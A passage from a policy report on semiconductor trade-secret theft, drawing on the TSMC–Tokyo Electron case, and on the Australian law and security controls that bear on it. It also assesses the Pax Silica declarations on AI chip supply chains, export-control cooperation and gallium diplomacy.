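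Lu deleted the photographs Chen Li-ming had uploaded, but the files then reappeared, for reasons nobody has explained. She told her employer about this, and her employer told the investigators. *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026) reports that the court took her disclosure into account when it suspended her sentence.

The fine is suspended for three years on condition that the company pays NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. These payments total roughly 0.03% of the Tokyo Electron group's annual sales, so the risk of losing TSMC as a customer was probably a much stronger punishment. The group replaced the chairman and president of its Taiwanese unit.

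TSMC told the court that the secrets went no further than Tokyo Electron Taiwan and its Japanese parent. TSMC and Tokyo Electron both have an interest in that being true, since TSMC depends on Tokyo Electron's machines, but no public evidence contradicts it. The court did not find that Tokyo Electron had organised the theft. Still, a supplier that receives a customer's test data from a new marketing employee should ask where he got it.

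### Which controls failed

TSMC limited each file to staff who needed it, which kept Chen Wei-chieh out until he obtained a colleague's password. If each employee had also needed a physical security key to log in, the password alone would not have been enough. A key would not have stopped Wu and Ko, who were entitled to open the files. The company needed a different safeguard against them: rules on where staff could open sensitive documents, for example only on site and away from visitors.

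The check on Chen Li-ming when he left does not seem to have worked either. A review of his last few months of file access might have revealed the hundreds of short visits. In another case, 三立新聞網 reports that a senior engineer connected remotely to TSMC's servers shortly before leaving and photographed secret files. TSMC caught him, and he received a suspended sentence with restrictions on working for competitors.

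An equipment supplier's staff have good reasons to meet the engineers who use its machines, so a meeting between Chen and his old colleagues would have looked normal. TSMC could have required them to exchange test results only through a shared folder that logged every file. The supplier could have scanned its storage for documents marked as TSMC's.

Companies sometimes avoid court because they fear a trial will expose their secrets. Taiwanese courts can reduce this risk. In another TSMC case in 2026, the court let the defendant and his lawyer read certain files only on its premises and forbade copying or photographs. The files concerned a specialised 0.13-micron process. That generation of chipmaking is more than 20 years old but can evidently still hold secrets worth protecting.

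### Recruitment and lawful job changes

Some schemes target staff as well as documents. In July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). The case grew out of an inquiry into an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military. Prosecutors say that a man from Hong Kong recruited the manager, and that the two planned a semiconductor materials analysis company in China that would hire TSMC's engineers (吳, 2026, *台積電前副理淪共諜！「藍海計畫」竊21件機密 遭起訴求刑7年*). They are seeking a seven-year sentence, but the court has not yet tested their claims.

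The same company might have broken no law if it had instead advertised for engineers and paid them well. An engineer who changes jobs inevitably takes along years of experience, including knowledge of which experiments failed.

Employers can delay such moves with non-compete clauses, but they have to pay for them. Taiwanese law caps these clauses at two years and requires compensation of at least half the employee's monthly wage. 章 describes a purchasing manager to whom TSMC paid 18 months' compensation in one lump sum soon after he left, at a rate of NT$65,015 a month:

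18 × 65,015 ≈ NT$1.17 million (about US$37,000)

Within five months of leaving he had joined a Chinese chip group anyway, and TSMC had to sue him.

TSMC had more success against Liang Mong-song, a senior research director who left in 2009. After his two-year non-compete expired, he joined Samsung, but a court barred him from working there until the end of 2015. The judges accepted that he could hardly avoid using TSMC's secrets in the job. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and helped it reach more advanced processes. The court order still gave TSMC a few years of protection, which matters a lot in an industry where secrets quickly become outdated.

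Exit interviews depend on honest answers. When TSMC senior vice-president Lo Wei-jen retired in July 2025, the company's general counsel reminded him of his duties and asked about his plans. TSMC says he replied that he was going to an academic institution. He joined Intel that October. TSMC has sued him, and Intel says it has no reason to believe the allegations have merit.

A company that contracts to share know-how with a joint venture may find that it cannot control its partner. The British chip designer Arm sold 51% of its Chinese unit to local investors in 2018. Two years later the unit's board dismissed its chief executive, but he held the company seal, which Chinese law requires for many official acts, and stayed until 2022. Australia screens foreign purchases of sensitive firms, but a licensing deal or an overseas joint venture may not involve a purchase in Australia.

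### What espionage costs Australia

Australia appears not to have publicly prosecuted anyone for stealing chip or quantum hardware designs, but this is weak evidence that no such thefts have happened. A start-up may never discover a theft, or may keep quiet to avoid alarming investors, and ASIO often prefers to disrupt spying without going to court.

In July 2025 ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, said the agency had disrupted 24 major cases of espionage and foreign interference in three years. In one, a visiting academic with links to a foreign government broke into a restricted technology laboratory and filmed inside it. Burgess did not name the laboratory or the technology. He also warned that more than 35,000 Australians said in their profiles on a single professional networking site that they had access to sensitive information. A foreign recruiter could use those profiles to make a list of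 people to approach.

The best-documented Australian case in related hardware is that of Codan, an Adelaide metal detector maker. In 2011 hackers stole designs from the laptop of an employee visiting China, and counterfeiters later sold cheap copies in Africa. Codan's annual profit fell from A$45 million to A$9.2 million in the year to June 2014, although a lower gold price probably also hurt sales.

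In his speech, Burgess introduced an estimate by the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, that espionage cost Australia A$12.5 billion in 2023–24. The institute added the direct losses from known incidents to the indirect cost of preventing and responding to espionage. Foreign hackers' theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property accounted for nearly A$2 billion, or about 16% of the total.

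The institute calls its estimate conservative because it leaves out undetected thefts and harm that is hard to price, such as a lost military advantage. But the total includes spending on security, so it would rise if companies bought more protection and lost fewer secrets. It also contains little information about chips. The A$2 billion covers theft by hackers, so it would not include a case where an engineer in Sydney let a friend photograph a laptop screen. The figure helps show that the problem is large, but it is not useful for deciding how much a chip company should spend.

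### The same theft under Australian law

Since 2018, Australia's Criminal Code has made it an offence to steal trade secrets for a foreign government, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the person dishonestly took, copied, sold or disclosed the information, or did something similar. The information must not be generally known in the trade, and must have commercial value that disclosure could reduce. The owner must also have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, so leaving designs in an unsecured folder could weaken the prosecution's case.

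Finally, the person must have acted for or with a foreign government, or been directed, funded or supervised by one. Some state-controlled companies count as part of a foreign government, but a private company with a minority state shareholder might not. If Chen Li-ming had copied a Sydney firm's files for a privately owned Japanese supplier, this offence would not apply.

Other laws would cover some of what he did. The Corporations Act punishes employees who dishonestly exploit their position and also covers the misuse of information from a job, including by former employees. Someone who logged in with a colleague's password could face up to two years in prison for unauthorised access to restricted data. The firm could also sue for breach of confidence and ask a court to order the return of its files, which may be faster than waiting for the police.

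Australia has no equivalent of the charge against Tokyo Electron Taiwan. Prosecutors would normally have to show that the supplier was itself at fault, for example because its managers authorised the theft or its culture encouraged it. But since September 2024 Australian companies have been liable for failing to prevent foreign bribery unless they had adequate procedures against it. Parliament could extend that model to trade secret theft. It should limit the new offence to companies that benefit from the theft, because otherwise a small firm could face prosecution over an employee who acted against its interests.

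### What universities are expected to do

Much of Australia's quantum know-how begins in universities. A joint government and university taskforce published the *Guidelines to Counter Foreign Interference* for them in 2019 and revised it in 2021. It covers governance, training, checks on partners and cyber security. Under the guidelines, a university should make a senior executive responsible for the risk, ask staff in sensitive fields about foreign jobs and funding, and find out who would ultimately benefit from a research partnership.

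The guidelines are voluntary and tell universities to act in proportion to the risk, which is sensible because a quantum laboratory faces more risk than a drama school. Declarations help when an academic has an undisclosed second job abroad, but they would not have revealed Chen Li-ming's scheme, because his helpers were ordinary employees doing a favour for a friend. In a quantum laboratory, individual logins and a record of who opened each design would protect better against that kind of theft.

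Spin-off companies fall outside the guidelines. A researcher may use the same laptop for work at the university and at the spin-off. The university and the spin-off should agree in writing which of them owns each design and whose security rules apply to it.

### A 50-person chip designer

Suppose a Sydney company with 50 employees designs low-power AI chips and has a foundry in Taiwan make them. It cannot afford TSMC's monitoring system. It holds both its own secret designs and the foundry's design kit, a set of confidential files that describe how to lay out a chip for the foundry's process. If the design kit leaks, the foundry could stop working with the company.

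The company should first list its most valuable files and who needs each one, which a small firm could do in a few days. It should also have every employee and contractor sign an agreement on confidentiality and ownership of designs. These steps cost little, and without them the company would struggle to convince a court that it had made reasonable efforts to protect its secrets.

Next it should keep the designs on a central server, let engineers work on them remotely without downloading them, and open each project only to the people assigned to it. An engineer who tests the chip's power supply does not need the layout of the whole processor. Each employee should have a security key and a spare, at about A$90 apiece:

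50 × 2 × A$90 = A$9,000

This would prevent most password borrowing. The server can also discourage photographs by displaying the user's name and the time faintly across the screen, so a leaked picture shows whose login was used. The name would not prove who took the picture, but people tend to be more careful with a document that has their name on it.

Next, the company should keep records of file access for at least two years, since the copying at TSMC lasted nearly that long. A manager could spend an hour a month checking them for bulk downloads and for people opening projects they do not work on. In a firm this small, the manager can usually just ask the engineer for an explanation.

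When an employee resigns, the company should reduce their access that day, review their last three months of file use, and collect their devices and security keys. It should also give them a written list of what remains confidential. It should do the same for contractors, who are easy to forget. Non-compete clauses are a poor use of money for most staff. Australian courts enforce only reasonable ones, and in March 2025 the government announced plans to ban them from 2027 for workers below the high-income threshold, which was then A$175,000 a year.

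The company should give suppliers, customers and possible investors only the files they need, in a separate folder with access that ends on a fixed date. An investor deciding whether to buy shares needs test results and accounts, not layout files. In a joint venture, the company could supply finished chips instead of the design. If the partner insisted on the design and walked away, the company would earn less, but it would still own a design that the partner could not easily copy.

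Software that analyses staff behaviour can wait until the company is several times larger. The free security advice that ASIO and its partner agencies publish for technology start-ups is a better place to begin than an expensive consultant.

Most of these measures would annoy engineers a little, and some would slow them down. Chip designers often solve problems by looking at a colleague's work, so strict limits on every file could cost a small company more than a leak would. Such a company should apply the tightest limits to a few things, such as the final layout and the foundry's design kit, and leave the rest open to its staff.

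### Suspicion by nationality

TSMC engineers passed secrets to the local unit of a Japanese supplier, so watching only Chinese employees would not have helped the company. 章 notes that Taiwan wrote its trade secret laws mainly with China in mind, yet the two prominent disputes of 2025 involved a Japanese partner and an American competitor.

Even good monitoring mostly flags innocent people, because leakers are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, one of whom is leaking secrets. Its software has a 90% chance of flagging the leaker and a 1% chance of flagging each honest engineer. On average it will flag 0.9 leakers and about 10 honest people:

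0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.99) ≈ 8%

A flagged engineer is therefore about 92% likely to be innocent. If the company monitors only staff born in China, those staff will face all the false accusations, and a leaker born elsewhere will go unnoticed.

The United States has seen how action against espionage can alarm scientists. In 2018 its Justice Department began the China Initiative, which targeted economic espionage but also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese links. Several of those cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022. In a survey of about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, published in 2023, 42% said they were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, Australia has few chip engineers and should avoid driving any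 away.

Foreign pressure is still a real risk. Chinese law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and officials can threaten relatives who live in China. An engineer in that position is a potential victim as well as a risk, and is more likely to ask for help from an employer who has not treated them as a suspect. The company should give staff a confidential way to report an approach and promise not to dismiss them for doing so.

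Export control law requires employers to consider citizenship before sharing listed technology, but a company should not apply that test elsewhere. It can base access on the project and review the files of everyone who resigns, wherever they were born.

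## Pax Silica: what Australia's agreement with its partners adds

A Sydney chip designer can secure its own files, but Australian officials need other governments' help to trace a server after it leaves for a destination such as Johor. They could seek that help through Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that have promised to cooperate on AI supply chains. In its first year, the group produced two declarations and several plans, but no working system for tracing chips or checking buyers.

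### What Australia signed

Australia signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, along with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) is about a page long. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and work together on everything from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. They also want to build trusted data centres, fibre-optic cables and communications systems.

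The agreement has one sentence on sensitive technology, in which the governments "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" against undue access, influence or control. "Respective" means that each country keeps its own rules. Australia could ask Singapore to help enforce an Australian permit, but Singapore has not promised to adopt Australian or American controls.

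*Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) reports that the declaration is non-binding. Its most valuable promise for Australia is probably to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. Singapore also signed the declaration but still came under the US licence requirement of November 2026, so Australia should not assume that signing protects its licence-free access.

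Pax Silica's membership had grown quickly to 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI. The EU joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). A larger group can cover more smuggling routes, but its members will be more reluctant to share secrets with one another.

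### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten of the governments, including Australia's, signed a second declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes its two main definitions. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could, for example, give a hostile power a military advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate shipping.

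These definitions give officials a common vocabulary, but they would not help an exporter decide whether an A100 server needs a permit. The declaration also creates no automatic trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

Taiwan and Malaysia, which both featured in the case of the Shanghai rack, did not sign, though the Lowy Institute lists Taiwan as a non-signatory participant in the wider initiative. Many AI servers are first shipped from Taiwan, so any tracing system that leaves out Taiwan's export records will miss that first shipment.

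### Announcements and results

*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), from a small outlet that links to official documents, gives the best public account of the money. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) covers the protests in the Philippines.

| Part of the initiative | What governments announced | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | In March 2026, the US State Department said it intended to allocate US$250 million | No confirmed spending |
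| Silicon Highway, a cargo-checking system | In August, the State Department offered up to US$50 million, starting in Panama | Applications closed on 20 August; no confirmed winner by 17 November |
| Working groups | The ten governments proposed five in November | No reported results |
| Technology hub in the Philippines | A site about the size of 3,000 football fields | Still a proposal; tens of thousands of people have protested |
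| Shared rules | Cooperation on enforcing each country's own policies | Broad common definitions |

The US$250 million would be foreign assistance, which usually goes to countries poorer than Australia, and the State Department still had to work with Congress to allocate it. No project in Australia appears to have received money through Pax Silica. The working groups would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. Australia could raise chip diversion in the security and resilience group, if it meets.

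### What partners could do together

**Sharing the names of suspect buyers** would help cover the period before they are publicly listed. BIS put Megaspeed on its public Entity List 17 months after NVIDIA had stopped selling to the company. An Australian distributor that checked the list during those months would not have found Megaspeed on it. If BIS had given the name to Defence Export Controls (DEC) in confidence, DEC could have examined any Australian sale to Megaspeed more closely.

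A confidential list can also harm innocent companies, which may never learn why suppliers refuse them. Each entry should therefore include the supporting evidence and expire after a year unless the government that supplied it renews it. Australia could start by sharing the list with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, with which it already exchanges intelligence through the Five Eyes partnership. But Five Eyes does not include Singapore or Japan, both of which have featured in diversion cases.

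Pax Silica has not visibly improved cooperation on investigations. Singapore and the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration three days after Singapore complained about the lack of American help in its Megaspeed inquiry.

**Recognising each other's end-user checks** would save a lot of travel. BIS could accept DEC's count of GPUs in Melbourne, and DEC could rely on a Singaporean officer's visit to a company that had bought servers from Sydney.

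If partners accept each other's inspections without question, one bad inspection could mislead several governments. A partner that accepted the allegedly staged inspection in Taiwan would have approved the same false customer. Governments should exchange the serial numbers checked, the inspection date and the name of whoever chose the sample, so that a partner can judge the inspection for itself. Pax Silica has no public scheme for doing this.

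Pax Silica has a specific proposal for only one task, tracing shipments across borders. The proposed system, the Silicon Highway, would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use AI to identify risky shipments. Companies with trusted status would get faster processing. The US State Department has left applicants to propose the technical standard, so Australian customs cannot yet know whether its systems would be compatible.

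The proposed system would also verify shipments cryptographically. This would show whether anyone had altered a record, but not whether the exporter had told the truth. For example, a smuggler could have validly signed the false cargo descriptions that Malaysian customs found.

Comparing the exporting country's records with the importing country's would catch more diversions. Suppose Taiwan had sent Malaysia the Shanghai rack's serial number when Gigabyte shipped it in late 2025. If Malaysia had no record of the rack arriving within 30 days, or had a record of it leaving again, officials could have started asking questions in early 2026, many months before journalists found it.

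Australia and Singapore could try this between themselves with a few hundred servers. They would need customs forms with a field for GPU serial numbers, an officer in each country to follow up mismatches, and a rule on how each government may use the other's data. For Australia, Panama is a strange place to begin, because none of the reported routes in the Taiwanese, Singaporean and Malaysian cases ran through it.

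Work to align export control lists is already under way outside Pax Silica. The group's members could speed it up by agreeing on a single performance threshold for AI chips, which the San Francisco definitions appear to lack.

### What gallium is worth in a negotiation

Australia needs American chips and wants American intelligence about suspect buyers, so it has to offer something in return. Of the minerals it could offer, Australian officials and analysts mention gallium most often. Producers can recover this metal while refining alumina, and Western Australia has some of the world's largest alumina refineries.

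Manufacturers use gallium in radar, the radio parts of mobile phones and the lasers that send data between servers. A GPU is mostly silicon, so a gallium shortage would hurt defence companies and makers of optical links well before it stopped NVIDIA producing chips.

China produces nearly all of the world's gallium and has shown it is willing to exploit this. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* cites China's 2023 export controls on gallium and germanium as an example of economic pressure. In December 2024, China banned gallium exports to the United States until a trade truce 11 months later.

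In October 2025, two months before the Washington summit, Australia and the United States agreed to support a gallium plant at Wagerup, south of Perth, with a planned capacity of 100 tonnes a year. The two governments put this at up to 10% of world supply. Even at US$1,000 a kilogram, a high price by past standards, a year's output would not be worth much:

100,000 kg × US$1,000 = US$100 million

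Megaspeed's affiliates imported more than that in NVIDIA hardware in an average month. The plant is valuable to the United States because there are few other suppliers. American manufacturers use roughly 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, not counting the gallium in imported wafers, so Wagerup could meet that demand and have plenty left for Japan.

Merchant wants Australia to add a second plant at Pinjarra and become a leading supplier outside China. A second plant would make allied supply more secure, but it might add less bargaining power than the first if Wagerup already meets most American demand. It would be more valuable if Japan, South Korea and European countries also agreed to buy from it.

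Australia also cannot easily threaten to withhold gallium. The United States would have rights to buy some of Wagerup's output, and breaking that agreement would damage an alliance that matters far more to Australia than gallium does. Australia would do better to bargain before signing, while the American government wants a plant that Australia has not yet promised.

At the White House in October 2025, the Australian and US leaders agreed on critical minerals and committed to negotiate a Technology Prosperity Deal, a framework for cooperation on AI and other technologies. Merchant takes this as a sign that minerals and defence helped persuade Washington to negotiate. But the deal was still unfinished in August 2026, and Merchant concludes that none of Australia's assets yet gives it the leverage it needs.

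A large producer can also push prices down until a new competitor fails. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* argues that private investors will stay cautious without long-term purchase agreements, price floors or strategic reserves. Pax Silica provides none of these by itself, and the American purchase rights at Wagerup came from the separate bilateral agreement.

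Australia has assets besides minerals. The Lowy Institute warns against defining the country's role by its geology, and notes that in 2024 Australia attracted more data centre investment than any country except the United States. Merchant proposes offering land and energy for training American models, and having Australia's AI Safety Institute study what adversaries' AI systems can do.

Australia should ask for specific things in return, such as confidential warnings about suspect buyers and, for its cloud companies, the exemption that American ones have when they send chips to Southeast Asia. Each would be a small concession for the United States and easier to verify than a general promise of access.

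### Framework, slogan or trap

The Strategist calls Pax Silica an "enabling framework" because it treats minerals, energy, chips and data centres as parts of one problem and makes it politically easier for governments to act together. But Australia already belonged to more than 30 agreements on minerals, technology and economic security, and those agreements had delivered too little. The Lowy Institute sees an opportunity in Pax Silica's vagueness, since countries that make proposals early can shape what the group does.

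Elcano is harsher, describing the original declaration as a political message that creates no new instruments and repackages existing US policies. A year later that judgement still looks mostly right about chip controls, although the Silicon Highway would be a real instrument if the State Department funded it. Elcano also thought the United States had left India out because it wanted only countries at the technological frontier, but India later joined.

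Other critics fear that Pax Silica will make Australia more dependent on Washington. Elcano expects the United States to favour allies over mere customers in a crisis, but to set the conditions for both. SLDinfo's *Australia and Pax Silica* (2026) describes the initiative as part of a larger American plan that also includes fighter aircraft sales and perhaps digital payments. It is hard to test whether these were planned together, but the dependence is real. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by suspending access for everyone.

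Australia would still need American chips and models if it left Pax Silica. Merchant argues that even A$5 billion of public money would buy only second-rate AI models, so Australia should accept the dependence and negotiate better terms. This dependence would become riskier if the group's talk of "trusted" vendors turned into a rule against buying from anyone else, because Australia would have fewer alternatives if an American supplier raised its prices or cut it off. Australia should refuse such a rule for ordinary commercial uses.

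China's foreign ministry criticised the pact after the San Francisco signing, saying that countries should not form exclusive blocs in AI, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The newspaper adds that cutting China out of supply chains will raise costs and slow development. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point about cost is fair, and Elcano expects some dependence on Chinese refining to last at least a decade.

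Neither declaration names China, and no public evidence links either one to Chinese retaliation against Australia. Beijing would also have to explain why it was punishing Australia and not the other signatories. It is more likely to react to specific Australian acts, such as refusing a permit to a well-known Chinese company or passing that company's name to Washington. Those acts would also do far more to stop diversion than a declaration would, so Australia should save its political capital for them.
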